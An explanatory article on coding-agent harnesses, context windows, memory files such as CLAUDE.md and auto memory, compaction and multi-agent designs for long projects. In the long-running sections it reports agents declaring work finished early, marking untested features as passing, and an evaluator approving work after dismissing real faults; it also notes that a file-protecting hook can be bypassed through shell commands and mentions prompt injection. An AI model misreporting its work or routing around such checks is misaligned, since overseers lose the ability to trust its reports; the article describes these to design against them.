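# Agent harnesses and memory files: how coding agents carry knowledge between sessions, and what stays unchanged in the model

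## What is an agent harness, and what stays fixed while it runs?

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a program that writes, tests and repairs software for a person. It contains a large language model, which takes in text and produces more text, and a surrounding layer of ordinary software called the agent harness. The harness supplies the model's input and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. Anthropic describes its own product this way, "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it."

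The distinction between model and harness helps explain how a coding agent can return to a project after a week, pick up roughly where it stopped, and sometimes do a job better the second time, even though its model hasn't changed. The harness and the files on disk carry over whatever the agent keeps from earlier sessions.

### Weights, tokens and the context window

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose output depends on its input and on billions of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training sets the values of these weights. In the first and longest phase, pretraining, a training program shows the model an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next word. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* explains that the facts a model can recite are a side effect of learning to predict text.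 These facts are usually called parametric memory.

The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For Claude, one token is about 3.5 characters of English, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software running the model picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because the choice is random, the same input can produce different outputs.

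The context window is the limited amount of text that the model can take into account in one call. It has to hold both the input and the output, according to Bolin (2026), *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* gives the current limit in Claude Code as one million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, for models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. An agent fills the window with source files and the output of commands, and a single large file can take up thousands of tokens. Accuracy and recall also fall as the number of tokens grows, an effect called context rot, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*. So the harness can include only a selection of the material it has.

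### The agent loop

*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (March 2026) defines the harness broadly as the whole execution system outside the model. Among other things, this system determines what text the model receives, which tools it may call, where state is stored and when a run may stop. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) defines a harness more narrowly as a system for managing context that aims to give the model what it needs at each step and nothing irrelevant or misleading. The narrower definition is more useful here because the current job can influence the model only through the text the model receives.

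The harness does its work in a loop. Anthropic illustrates it with a small repair, in which a user asks Claude Code to fix the failing tests in a file named auth.ts:

1. The harness assembles the first input. It contains standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools, any notes that the harness loads at the start, and the user's request.
2. The model's output is a tool call, in this case a request to run the project's tests. The model cannot run anything itself; it has only produced text that names a tool and a command. The harness runs the command and adds the result, three failures, to the context.
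3. The harness calls the model again with the longer text. This time the output requests the contents of auth.ts and of the matching test file, and the harness adds both.
4. On the third call the output contains a change to auth.ts, followed by a request to run the tests again. The harness edits the file on disk and runs them. All three pass, and that result goes into the context too.
5. On the fourth call the output is a plain sentence reporting the fix, with no tool call in it. The harness treats this as the end of the job and hands control back to the user.

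Codex works the same way. Each new input begins with an exact copy of the previous one and adds the latest output and tool result at the end, so the harness resends the earlier material with every call. Suppose a job starts with 20,000 tokens of context and each pass through the loop adds 2,000. By the hundredth call, the context has grown to 218,000 tokens and the harness has sent about 11.9 million in total. Vendors save time and money by caching, which means reusing the computation for the part of the text that has not changed. The cache adds no information that is not already in the text.

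### Why the weights are the same after a session

One line of notation describes every one of those calls:

y ~ p_θ(y | z)

Here θ (theta) stands for the weights, z for the text that the harness assembles, and y for the model's output. The symbol ~ means that y is a random draw from a probability distribution, and the vertical bar means "given". Since the model produces its output token by token, the distribution is a product:

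p_θ(y | z) = p_θ(y₁ | z) × p_θ(y₂ | z, y₁) × p_θ(y₃ | z, y₁, y₂) × …

The loop then amounts to a rule for building the next input. If o is the result of the tool call, then

z_next = z followed by y followed by o.

During the repair of auth.ts, z grew three times and one file on disk changed, but the weights θ stayed the same. The computation only reads the weights, no matter how long the session lasts or how well it goes. A model is called frozen when its weights do not change while it is in use.

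The model's weights also stay the same between sessions, provided the user keeps to the same model. Each Claude model ID refers to one fixed version, and Anthropic states in *Model IDs and versioning* that it does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing ID. An improved version appears under a new name.

So if the same agent on the same model behaves systematically differently in a later session, the cause must lie outside θ. Chance explains one-off differences. *Inference after coding agents* (2026), which treats the agent as a statistical instrument, formalizes this by describing a new run from the same starting inputs, in a fresh copy of the workspace, as the same mapping with a new random draw. A lasting difference comes either from z, for instance when the harness has added a note from the previous session, or from the files and tools the agent acts on. For example,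 if an earlier session left behind a script that sets up the test environment correctly, a later session can issue the same test command as before and get a better result, even though the model's output is the same.

Strictly, the argument holds only for the same model, under the same settings, on the same serving software. A request to the model carries settings, such as how much reasoning the model should do before it answers, that are part of neither θ nor z. The vendor can also change the serving software. Anthropic says that updates to its request routing, safety classifiers or sampling logic occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour even though the weights are identical.

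In spring 2026, many Claude Code users complained that the model had become worse, although θ had not changed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product around the model. In March, the company lowered the default reasoning effort setting. Later that month, a bug began to delete the model's earlier reasoning from the context on every turn once a session had been idle for more than an hour. The agent kept working without a record of the reasons for its previous steps, and users described it as forgetful and repetitive. In April, engineers added an instruction to the system prompt limiting the length of replies, which lowered the scores of both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 by about 3% on one evaluation. The company fixed the problems by reversing all three changes, without retraining the model.

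The reverse comparison keeps the harness constant and changes the weights. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it approached its context limit, so Anthropic's engineers added context resets to their harness. Claude Opus 4.5 did not do this in the same harness, and the resets had become, as Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* puts it, "dead weight". Behaviour depends on both θ and z, so an outside observer can't tell from behaviour alone which of them has changed.

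### Learning in the context and learning in the weights

The notation also helps to keep apart several terms that are easy to confuse.

In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour caused by what is in its context window, with the weights unchanged. When the context changes from z to z′, the output follows p_θ(y | z′). The effect lasts only while the text that caused it remains in the context. A typical case is a prompt with a few worked examples of an unfamiliar task. In a loose sense, it also happened in the repair above, when the list of failing tests entered the context and the model's next output targeted the relevant files.

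Fine-tuning is further training that changes the model's weights from θ to θ′. The new weights apply to every input from then on, including inputs unrelated to the training material.

Continual learning means improving through a sequence of experiences while keeping what was learned earlier. An agent that masters its tenth project but can no longer do the first has not learned continually. The definition doesn't require the improvement to be in the model's weights, although the term comes from research on training neural networks, where it was natural to assume so.

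Researchers in this area have struggled most with catastrophic forgetting, in which training a model on something new destroys earlier abilities because the same weights serve the old task and the new one. This cannot happen to a frozen model while it is in use. But an agent can still lose correct behaviour when someone changes its notes, prompts or stored procedures, as happened in a mild form with the instruction about shorter replies. This can fairly be called harness-level forgetting.

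### Where an agent can hold information

When the context window is nearly full, the harness replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary so that work can continue in the same session. This is called compaction, and it loses detail, which may include instructions the user gave early on. People cannot always read the summary. In Codex, it includes an encrypted item that only OpenAI's servers can decode. The original messages are recoverable only if the harness has stored them somewhere else.

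That makes compaction one of several places where information can sit, and they differ a good deal in how long they last.

| Place | What it holds | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | General knowledge and skills from training | As long as the vendor offers the model; no session alters them |
| Context window | Instructions, conversation, file contents and tool results | Until compaction or the end of the session |
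| Compaction summary | A shortened version of the earlier conversation | The rest of the session, or until the next compaction shortens it again |
| Transcript on disk | The full record of a session | In Claude Code, until a set retention period runs out |
| Memory files and skill files | Notes and instructions; stored procedures, sometimes with code | Until a person or an agent edits or deletes them |
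| Project files | The code and tests, and the record of past changes | As long as the project keeps them |

A memory file is any file that persists between sessions and that the harness or agent reads back into the context window. A skill file contains a procedure that the agent loads when a task needs it. Anthropic exempts memory files from the clean-up that deletes old transcripts. Some systems also reread past sessions and notes between tasks to correct and merge the notes. The general term for this is consolidation, but Anthropic calls it "dreaming".

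The model's weights affect every output without having to be fetched. Anything else, such as a memory file, affects an output only if it is in the model's context when the model generates that output.

### Why a new session starts blank

A session is one run of an agent, and it begins with a new context window. By default the interface to Claude is stateless, so Anthropic tells developers to send the full conversation history with each request. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, even within a session. In the repair of auth.ts, the model had the three failures from the first test run available in the fourth call only because the harness had sent them again. A new session starts blank because the harness starts a new list of messages and leaves the old one on disk. If the user resumes the old session instead, the harness reads the transcript back in and the conversation continues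 from where it stopped.

At every call, the model starts with only its weights and the text it is given. Anthropic compares written notes to the film *Memento*, whose main character cannot form new memories and relies on messages to himself. The comparison is apt, but it overstates the model's memory, because the character can hold a thought for a few minutes.

Suppose an agent spends most of Monday's session finding out that a project's tests fail unless a database server is running on the same machine, and writes this down in a memory file. On Tuesday the harness loads the note, and the agent's first command starts the server. In practice the agent has improved, because without the note the same model would have to repeat Monday's search. Researchers measure what memory adds by comparing the agent with a memory-wiped baseline, in which the same agent does the same tasks with its stored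 state erased before each one. Even a clear gain may not come from better memory. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, cautions that a harness can also raise performance by giving the model better access to tools. Tuesday's session would have gone just as well if a human colleague had written the note. The model's weights, θ, are the same on both days, and the note can do nothing on its own, so it is unclear what has learned.

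## How does Claude Code carry knowledge from one session to the next?

Claude Code carries notes like Monday's into later sessions mainly through two kinds of file. CLAUDE.md files contain instructions, which people usually write. Auto memory is a folder of notes that the agent writes for itself. The harness loads part of this material at the start of every session, before the user types anything, and leaves the rest on disk until it is needed.

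### CLAUDE.md files

A CLAUDE.md file is plain text with simple formatting, and it typically lists the commands that build and test a project, its coding conventions and its folder layout. Anthropic recommends adding a line when the agent repeats a mistake, or when users notice they are retyping a correction from the last session. Users can write the file by hand or ask the agent to add to it. They can also run the `/init` command, which has the agent study the code and draft a first version.

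The files can be stored in several places. The table, based on Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, lists the files in the order they load, from broadest to most specific.

| Scope | Location | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Organization | A system folder, for example `/etc/claude-code/CLAUDE.md` on Linux | Everyone who uses the machine |
| User | `~/.claude/CLAUDE.md` | One person, in all projects |
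| Project | `CLAUDE.md` or `.claude/CLAUDE.md` in the project folder | Everyone who works on the project |
| Local | `CLAUDE.local.md` in the project folder | One person, in this project only |

Claude Code also checks for a `CLAUDE.md` file in every folder above the one where the user starts it. A session that starts in `foo/bar/` loads `foo/CLAUDE.md` and then `foo/bar/CLAUDE.md`.

The harness joins all these files together, and none of them replaces another. If the user's CLAUDE.md file asks for tabs and the project's asks for two spaces, both requests reach the model, and Anthropic warns that Claude may follow either one. Many programs instead let a project's setting override the user's general setting of the same name. Anthropic's *Extend Claude Code* explains that Claude Code also lets one skill file override another of the same name, following a fixed order of priority.

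Large projects often have further CLAUDE.md files in their subfolders. Claude Code loads these only when the agent reads or edits another file in the same subfolder. A rule file, stored in `.claude/rules/`, can begin with a list of path patterns so that it loads only when the agent works on a matching file. For example, a rule about checking user input in the API code can use the pattern `src/api/**/*.ts`, so it takes up no space in a session about documentation. A rule file without patterns loads at the start of the session, like the main CLAUDE.md.

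In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that when a project's rules conflicted with the user's, the project's had higher priority because they loaded later. By November, it was telling users that neither set overrides the other and that they should keep the two consistent.

A CLAUDE.md file can also import other files through references such as `@docs/git-instructions.md`. The harness inserts the text of the imported file, which can import others in turn, up to four levels deep. Imports help organize a long file, but they don't save tokens, because the imported text loads with the file that imports it. Claude Code asks the user for approval the first time a project's files import something from outside the project, since someone else may have added the import in a shared project.

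Anthropic advises keeping each CLAUDE.md file under 200 lines because a longer file takes up more context and makes the model less likely to follow what is in it. Anthropic doesn't support the figure of 200 with measurements. The actual limit for files that load at the start of a session is 4 MiB, which for English text would be about 1.2 million tokens, more than the whole context window. Researchers have separately tested whether instruction files help at all.

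Files that load on demand have a smaller size limit, which is 150,000 characters for recent models with a one-million-token window. If a file is longer, the model receives only the beginning and a note to open the file to read the rest.

According to Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026), these files tend to grow in shared projects because every team adds its own lines and nobody deletes any. The company suggests giving the file an owner and reviewing changes to it like code. The built-in `/doctor` check proposes cutting what the agent could work out from the code, such as folder layouts and dependency lists, while keeping pitfalls and the reasons behind decisions.

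Other coding agents, including Codex, read a file named AGENTS.md for the same purpose. In June 2026 Claude Code still ignored it unless a CLAUDE.md imported it. Recent versions read AGENTS.md directly, but by default only if there is no CLAUDE.md or CLAUDE.local.md in the working folder or above it. A developer who adds a CLAUDE.local.md with personal preferences to a project that relies on AGENTS.md can therefore unintentionally stop Claude Code from loading the team's instructions. Changing one setting makes it load both.

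### Auto memory

The agent writes auto memory during the session, using the same tools with which it edits any other file. Anthropic distinguishes four types of note:

- facts about the user, such as their role and working preferences
- feedback, meaning corrections from the user and approaches the user has confirmed
- project information that the code and its history don't show, such as deadlines and decisions
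- references to outside sources, such as the address of an issue tracker

The agent doesn't save something in every session, and it leaves out whatever it could work out from the code, including file paths, architecture and bug fixes. This exclusion is recent. In June 2026 Anthropic still listed build commands, debugging insights and architecture notes among the things Claude would save. The newer policy saves space and avoids notes that become false when the code changes, but the agent may have to work out the same thing again in the next session.

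Claude Code keeps the notes in a folder on the user's machine, `~/.claude/projects/<project>/memory/`. Each project has its own folder. Claude Code doesn't copy these folders to other machines or to cloud sessions, so two colleagues on the same project build up separate memories. Auto memory is on by default in local sessions, and users can read, edit or delete any note.

Each note has its own file, called a topic file, and an index named MEMORY.md records where each note is. At the start of a session, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines of MEMORY.md or the first 25 KB (about 7,000 tokens of English text), whichever comes first. The harness checks the size of the index whenever the agent writes to it. If the index is near the limit, the harness adds a reminder to the model's input to shorten it. If the index is over the limit, the harness still saves the text but returns an error with an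 instruction to rewrite the index, because the next session will not load anything past the cut-off.

Topic files don't load at the start of a session. The agent opens them with its ordinary file tools when they seem relevant. A detailed note therefore helps only if its index entry falls before the cut-off and describes the contents clearly enough for the agent to open the file. An entry such as "testing notes" may be too vague. The harness records when the agent last wrote each note, so a later session can take the note's age into account.

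### Skill files and subagents

Skill files keep almost everything out of the context until the agent needs it. A skill is a folder with a file named SKILL.md, which contains a short description followed by the procedure. At startup the harness loads only names and descriptions, which take up about 100 tokens per skill according to Anthropic. Fifty skills would take up about 5,000 tokens, however long their procedures are. The full text loads when the user types the skill's name or when the model calls the skill because its description fits the task. It then stays in the conversation for the rest of the session. The folder can also contain scripts, which the agent runs without loading their code into the context.

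People write most skills, but the agent can write some too. One built-in skill, `/verify`, builds and runs a program to check that a change works. If the project has no instructions for this yet, the agent works out how to start the program and writes the steps that worked into a new skill file, which later sessions follow. According to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, in earlier versions the agent added anything it learned on each run, and developers who shared the file kept running into conflicting edits. The agent now changes the file only when the recorded steps have caused a run to go wrong.

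A subagent is a separate run of a model that does part of the main agent's job. It starts with an empty context window and normally returns only a final report. In an example session in Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, a subagent reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns 420 tokens. Most subagents get the project's CLAUDE.md files, but they don't get the main agent's auto memory, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. The exception is a subagent that starts as a copy of the main conversation.

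Users can instead give a subagent its own memory, a separate folder with a MEMORY.md file subject to the same limits of 200 lines and 25 KB. The folder can cover all of a user's projects or just one, and a single-project folder can be private or shared with the team. A code-reviewing subagent can use its folder to build up a list of recurring faults that the main agent never loads.

### What survives compaction

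A session can lose information to compaction before it ends. Claude Code therefore reloads some of the material from disk after compaction, as it does at the start of a new session. The table draws on *Explore the context window* and Anthropic's more recent documentation.

| Material | After compaction |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Unchanged |
| Main CLAUDE.md and rules without path patterns | The harness reloads them from disk |
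| Auto memory index | The harness reloads it from disk |
| Subfolder CLAUDE.md files and rules with path patterns | Absent until the agent works on a matching file again |
| Skills already in use | The first 5,000 tokens of each return, up to 25,000 in total, starting with the most recent |
| Project files | Up to five return, the most recently modified first; for a file over 5,000 tokens, only its path |
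| Instructions the user typed in the conversation | Only what the summary retains |

Anthropic advises putting instructions that matter for the whole job in CLAUDE.md, not only in the conversation. But instructions in a subfolder's CLAUDE.md disappear without notice and return only when the agent next opens a file in that subfolder.

### Instructions and hooks

Anthropic describes both CLAUDE.md and auto memory as context, "not enforced configuration". The harness delivers the text of CLAUDE.md as a user message after the system prompt. The text changes how likely the model is to produce particular outputs, but the harness does nothing further to ensure that the model complies. Anthropic calls an instruction such as "never edit `.env`", a file where developers often keep passwords, "a request, not a guarantee".

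The model follows such a line most of the time. According to Anthropic, it can fail to in a long session, in an ambiguous situation, or because of a prompt injection (a hostile instruction hidden in a file the agent reads). Vague wording also makes failure more likely, so Anthropic recommends instructions concrete enough to check, such as "Run `npm test` before committing" instead of "Test your changes".

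A hook is a command that the harness itself runs at a fixed point in its loop. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* includes one that protects `.env`. When the model's output requests an edit, the harness first passes the request to a short script, which compares the file's path with a list of protected names. If the script finds a match, it exits with code 2, which the harness treats as a refusal. The harness then skips the edit and adds the script's error message to the context so that the model can try something else.

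In the notation of the previous section, a line in CLAUDE.md changes z, the model's input, which makes a forbidden request less likely. The hook acts on y, the model's output, and blocks the request every time, whatever the context contains.

But a hook guarantees only what its code covers. The script in this example runs only when the agent uses its two file-editing tools, so the agent could still change `.env` with a shell command. Anthropic suggests adding permission rules that block some of those commands, and warns that others can still change the file unless the user also restricts which files commands can write to. Some hooks ask a model to judge the request. The harness runs these just as reliably, but the model's judgment can vary.

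Hooks can also supply information. For example, a hook that runs after each compaction can put a reminder back into the context, such as the name of the current task or a list of recent changes.

### A build step, from Monday to Tuesday

Suppose that on Monday a user asks Claude Code to fix a bug in a web application. The agent runs the tests with `npm test`, and they fail because files are missing from the `dist/` folder. The agent reads the project's configuration and finds that the tests use compiled files, which don't exist until somebody runs `npm run build`. It runs the build, repeats the tests and fixes the bug.

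Left to itself, the agent would probably not save this discovery, because it could work out the build step from the project's files again. So the user types "add this to CLAUDE.md". The model's next output is a request to edit the file, and the harness carries it out. The relevant part of the file now looks like this:

```markdown
# Commands
- Install dependencies with `npm ci`.
- Run `npm run build` before `npm test`: tests import the compiled files in dist/.
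```

The new line changes little on Monday, because Claude Code has already loaded CLAUDE.md for this session and doesn't read it again until compaction. The discovery is also still in the conversation.

On Tuesday the user starts a new session and asks for another repair. The table shows the input for the first call to the model. Except for the new line, the figures are representative ones that Anthropic published in May 2026, and the parts are in the same order as in its example.

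| Part of the input | Tokens |
|---|---|
| System prompt | 4,200 |
| Auto memory index | 680 |
| Information about the working folder and operating system | 280 |
| Names of tools from connected services | 120 |
| Skill descriptions | 450 |
| User's CLAUDE.md | 320 |
| Project's CLAUDE.md, as it was on Monday morning | 1,800 |
| The new line about the build | 23 |
| The user's request | 45 |
| **Total** | **7,918** |

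The new line has 82 characters, or about 23 tokens. The whole input fills less than 1% of a one-million-token window. With the line in the input, the model will most likely request the build first and then the tests, without repeating Monday's search.

The harness sends the line with every call, so it adds 920 input tokens over a session of 40 calls, most of them at the lower price for cached text. In Anthropic's example, the output of one test run takes up 1,200 tokens, and the harness resends that output with every later call too. Preventing one failed run early in a session therefore saves more tokens than the line adds. But the line also loads for every developer on the project, even in sessions where nobody runs the tests. A CLAUDE.md with 200 lines of this length would add about 4,600 tokens to every call.

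If the user had instead typed "remember that the tests need a build first" on Monday, the agent would have saved the fact in auto memory, where colleagues wouldn't benefit from it. The most reliable solution, which needs no memory, would have been to put the build in a script named `pretest`. The npm tool runs that script automatically before the tests, so `npm test` would then work for any person or agent, including one whose harness never loads CLAUDE.md.

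### How Codex differs

OpenAI's Codex similarly separates the instructions people write from the memories it can generate itself. The instructions go in AGENTS.md, which can apply to all of a user's projects, one project or a subfolder, according to Educative's *AGENTS.md*. A line there about the build step would do the same job as the line in CLAUDE.md. OpenAI's *Memories*, from May 2026, describes the generated memories as a helpful addition and advises keeping any rule that must always apply in AGENTS.md or the project's documentation. The feature was off by default at the time.

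The main difference is in when the notes are made and by which model. Claude Code's agent writes auto memory while it works. Codex waits until a conversation has been idle for some time and then processes its log in the background, in two steps:

1. **Extraction.** A model reads the log of one past conversation and draws out what could be useful later. Codex skips conversations that were very short or are still active, and removes passwords and other secrets from the result. In April 2026 this step used a small model, gpt-5.1-codex-mini, according to Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Memory Internals*.
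2. **Merging.** A model combines the extracts from many conversations into one folder of notes. The prompt for this step, *Memory Writing Agent*, sets the goal of helping future agents solve similar tasks with fewer tool calls and less reasoning. The folder contains a short summary, which always loads, and more detailed files for the agent to open when it needs them.

Users can choose a different model for each step. They can also exclude conversations in which the agent searched the web or used outside tools, which keeps text from unknown sources out of the notes. OpenAI advises against relying on hand edits to control these files, while Anthropic invites users to edit auto memory at any time.

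If the model writes notes after a conversation, it can see how the whole conversation turned out, including whether an early idea proved wrong. The agent can also concentrate on the job while it works. But the notes may not be ready when the next session begins. Vaughan describes extraction as a step that runs when Codex starts up, on conversations that have changed since the last extraction. If nobody opens Codex between Monday's session and Tuesday's, the agent may start work on Tuesday before the note about the build exists.

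## How do files keep a long project on course across many sessions?

A project that takes dozens of sessions needs much more in writing than a note about a build step, because in each session the agent has to find out what was finished earlier, what was left broken and what work remains. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares this to a software team working in shifts, where each new engineer arrives with no memory of the previous shift.

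Anthropic reports that even Claude Opus 4.5, running in a loop with compaction, failed to build a production-quality web application when given only a broad request such as "build a clone of claude.ai". Early on, the agent tried to build everything at once and ran out of context in the middle of a feature. It then started the next session with half-written code and no explanation, and spent much of that session getting the application to run again. Later in the project, the agent would start a new session, see several working features, and declare the whole job done. It also tended to mark features as complete without testing them as a user would.

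### The feature list and the other records

Anthropic's solution is to begin with a set-up session, in which an "initializer agent" prepares four things:

- `feature_list.json`, a list of everything the finished application must do
- `claude-progress.txt`, a log of what each session did
- `init.sh`, a script that starts the application's server
- a repository in git, the standard program for recording changes to code, with a first commit (a saved version of the project with a short message)

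Every later session runs a "coding agent", which completes one feature and updates the records. The two agents have the same system prompt, tools and harness, and differ only in the first user prompt.

For the copy of claude.ai, the feature list had more than 200 entries. Each one describes something a user can do and the steps for checking it. An entry in the same format might look like this:

```json
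{
  "category": "functional",
  "description": "Renaming a conversation changes its title in the sidebar",
  "steps": [
    "Open an existing conversation",
    "Enter a new title",
    "Look for the new title in the sidebar",
    "Reload the page and look again"
  ],
  "passes": false
}
```

Every entry's `passes` field starts as `false`. The prompt tells the coding agent to change only that field and states in strong terms that deleting or editing tests is unacceptable. Anthropic's engineers settled on JSON, a strict format for structured data, because the model was less likely to overwrite a JSON file than a Markdown one. But *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* (Prabaker and Wilson, 2026) points out that the format doesn't prevent destructive edits. A developer who wanted a guarantee could add a hook that rejects any edit that changes anything other than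 `passes`.

### One session from start to finish

A typical working session on the claude.ai copy goes like this:

1. The agent runs `pwd`, a command that prints the current folder, because it may edit files only there.
2. It reads the progress file, the feature list and the messages of the last 20 commits.
3. It runs `init.sh` to start the server, opens the application in an automated browser, sends a chat message and checks that a reply arrives. If an earlier session left something broken, the agent repairs that first.
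4. It picks the most important feature that still has `false` in its entry, and builds it.
5. It tests the feature in the browser, following the steps in the entry.
6. If the test succeeds, the agent changes `passes` to `true`, commits the code with a descriptive message and adds a summary to the progress file.

The harness then starts another session with an empty context window, and repeats this until every entry is `true`. The instructions for Anthropic's demonstration version, *autonomous coding*, allow 5 to 15 minutes for each working session. At one feature per session, 200 features would take 17 to 50 hours.

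Each record addresses a particular failure:

| Failure | Record | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Attempting everything at once | Feature list | The agent takes one entry per session |
| Declaring the project finished too early | Feature list | Entries with `false` show what is missing |
| Marking untested features as done | Feature list | The agent may enter `true` only after following the test steps |
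| Leaving bugs or unexplained changes behind | Git history and progress file | The next session can see what changed, and return to a version that worked |
| Working out again how to run the application | `init.sh` | One command starts the server |

The third row depends on how well the agent can test. According to Anthropic, browser tools improved the results dramatically, but the agent couldn't see the browser's own pop-up alerts, and features that relied on them had more bugs. An entry marked `true` therefore means only that the agent's own test succeeded.

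The same approach works outside web development. Mishra-Sharma (2026), in *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, used it to have Claude Opus 4.6 write a program that predicts the statistical properties of the afterglow of the Big Bang. CLASS, an established program, served as the reference. After a few days the new program agreed with CLASS to within 1% across its various outputs, though its accuracy was not acceptable in every regime. For a while, the agent tested its code at only one setting of the physical parameters, so its tests could miss faults that appeared at other settings. Mishra-Sharma also recommends a "Ralph loop" to keep the agent from stopping early. When the agent reports that it has finished, the harness sends it back to check, up to a set number of times.

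### How much do the saved files carry?

Anthropic published no figures on how often these failures occurred with and without the files. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *CompAct-Bench*. They took 96 software repairs that Claude Opus 4.8 had completed in all three attempts, and interrupted one successful run of each, some early and some late. The agent then had to finish the repair in no more steps than the original run had left. In one condition, it started over from the original code. In another, it had the partly repaired code but no record of the earlier work. In a third, it had both the partly repaired code and a summary of that work.

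| Point of interruption | Original code | Saved code only | Saved code and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of the way | 48.5% | 66.7% | 64.0% |
| 50% | 35.5% | 58.1% | 72.7% |
| 75% | 15.6% | 71.9% | 86.1% |

The first column of results falls partly by design, since an agent that starts over late has few steps left. The last two columns are more useful to compare. The saved code alone was enough for most of the repairs. Adding a summary gained about 14 percentage points in the later interruptions and nothing in the early ones, when there was little to report. Code preserves the effects of past work, but it doesn't show which alternatives the agent rejected or what it meant to do next, both of which a progress file can record.

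The trend was the opposite in web research, where the findings exist only in the conversation. The success rate after a summary fell from 52.9% when the interruption came early to 34.6% when it came late.

### Compaction or a fresh start

Anthropic's November design uses a context reset between sessions, in which the harness clears the context window and starts a new agent that continues the work from the files. Compaction summarizes the conversation instead. It needs no such files, but the agent depends on what the summary retains. A reset removes the clutter of a long conversation, but the new agent needs extra tokens and time to learn where the project stands. A reset also fails if the files are incomplete.

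Most coding sessions are too short for the choice to arise. *TraceLab* (2026) examined real sessions and found that 4.5% of those with Claude and 18.4% of those with Codex went through at least one compaction. The Codex sessions that were compacted averaged more than four compactions each. *CliffCompaction* (2026) notes that each new summary draws on the previous one, so details drop out or become distorted as compactions repeat.

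Even one summary can make an agent fail a task it could otherwise finish. Chen and colleagues interrupted repairs, web research and office tasks and had twelve recent models write the summaries, while the same agent resumed each task. Without interruption, the agent had solved every task in all three attempts. Working from the summaries, it finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with summaries by the best model, Claude Opus 5. Failed runs were more likely to repeat finished work when the summary lacked an important fact. Other summaries stated a guess as fact, which was more common in runs that stopped too early than in runs that used up their steps. The test was severe, because each summary could be only about a tenth as long as the original and the agent had no spare steps for recovering what was lost. A product that summarizes less aggressively should therefore lose less.

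*130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* describes a mathematician's long project in which an agent translated a topology textbook into computer-checkable proofs.

The usual advice is to keep status notes and start new sessions from them. *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* (2026) describes a researcher who preferred one long session, to keep what the agent had picked up, and twice reached a hard limit on how far the session could continue. Both times, the session could continue after its file was replaced with a much smaller copy from 18 December. This restored the agent's early context but removed the conversation of the following days.

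A harness can avoid some of this by storing the complete record outside the context window. Anthropic's hosted service, Managed Agents, keeps this record as a log of every event, and the agent can reread the part it needs.

### Planner, generator and evaluator

In March 2026 Anthropic published a more elaborate design. Rajasekaran (2026), in *Harness design for long-running application development*, divides the work among three agents:

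- The **planner** expands a request of one to four sentences into a full description of the product.
- The **generator** writes the code in stages called sprints, one feature at a time.
- The **evaluator** operates the running application in a browser, grades it and reports faults. If any grade falls below a fixed threshold, the sprint fails and the generator has to revise its work.

The planner leaves out technical details because a mistake in them would spread to everything built on them. Wilson says the earlier initializer had this problem, since its hundreds of entries could commit later sessions to a poor design. In the newer harness, the generator and the evaluator settle the details before each sprint. The generator proposes what to build and how to test it, the evaluator objects where the proposal is weak, and they exchange files until they agree. One such agreement, or "sprint contract",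 had 27 criteria for a level editor.

The harness uses a separate evaluator because agents tend to praise their own work. A second agent running the same model is also lenient, and in early runs the evaluator would find a real fault, argue that it was minor and approve the work anyway. But Anthropic found it much easier to make a separate evaluator strict than to make the generator self-critical. Prabaker adds that the evaluator works better without seeing the generator's reasoning, because seeing it can pass on mistaken confidence.

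Rajasekaran compared the full harness with a single agent on the same request, a program for making retro video games. Both used Claude Opus 4.5. Understanding Data's *Generator-Evaluator Harness Design* lists the figures:

| | Single agent | Full harness |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | 20 minutes | 6 hours |
| Cost | $9 | $200 |

The harness took 18 times as long and cost about 22 times as much. The single agent's program looked plausible, but its central feature was broken, because the characters in a finished game didn't respond to the keyboard. With the harness, the game was playable, although one level had a wall too high to jump over. The evaluator had tried to play the game and caught faults that reading the code might have missed. One fault, in how the server matched web addresses to functions, had passed the automated tests of individual parts.

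Some of the $200 also paid for a bigger product. The planner turned the one-sentence request into 16 features, including music and an AI assistant for designing levels, so the two setups weren't building the same thing. The comparison rests on one run of each, and the designer of the harness judged the results. It also leaves out a cheaper option, in which a user tells the single agent that the keys do nothing and pays a few more dollars for a repair. The result supports having something other than the generator test the program, but it doesn't establish that six hours and three agents are the best way to test it.

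### Assumptions that expire

Rajasekaran treats every part of a harness as an assumption about something the model can't do alone. The clearest case is the context reset, which Anthropic had added because compaction alone didn't stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from finishing too early. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer needed it, so the March harness ran as one continuous session with compaction. (In their talk, Prabaker dated the change one model later, to Claude Opus 4.6.)

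Rajasekaran then tested the remaining parts of the harness. Cutting it back radically lost the original performance without showing which parts had mattered, so Rajasekaran next tried removing one part at a time. The release of Opus 4.6 during this work was a further reason to simplify.

| Part | Assumed weakness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Context resets | The model stops early near its limit | Dropped with Opus 4.5 |
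| Sprints | The model loses its way without small units of work | Dropped with Opus 4.6 |
| Evaluation after each sprint | Faults build up unnoticed | Reduced to checks after a complete build |
| Planner | The model starts without a plan and builds too little | Kept |

The simpler harness built a music production program in about four hours for $124. Because this was a different task, the lower cost doesn't show how much simplifying the harness saved. The generator worked coherently for more than two hours without sprints, but the evaluator still found serious gaps, including a record button that didn't record. Rajasekaran concludes that an evaluator is worth its cost only when the current model can't do the task reliably alone.

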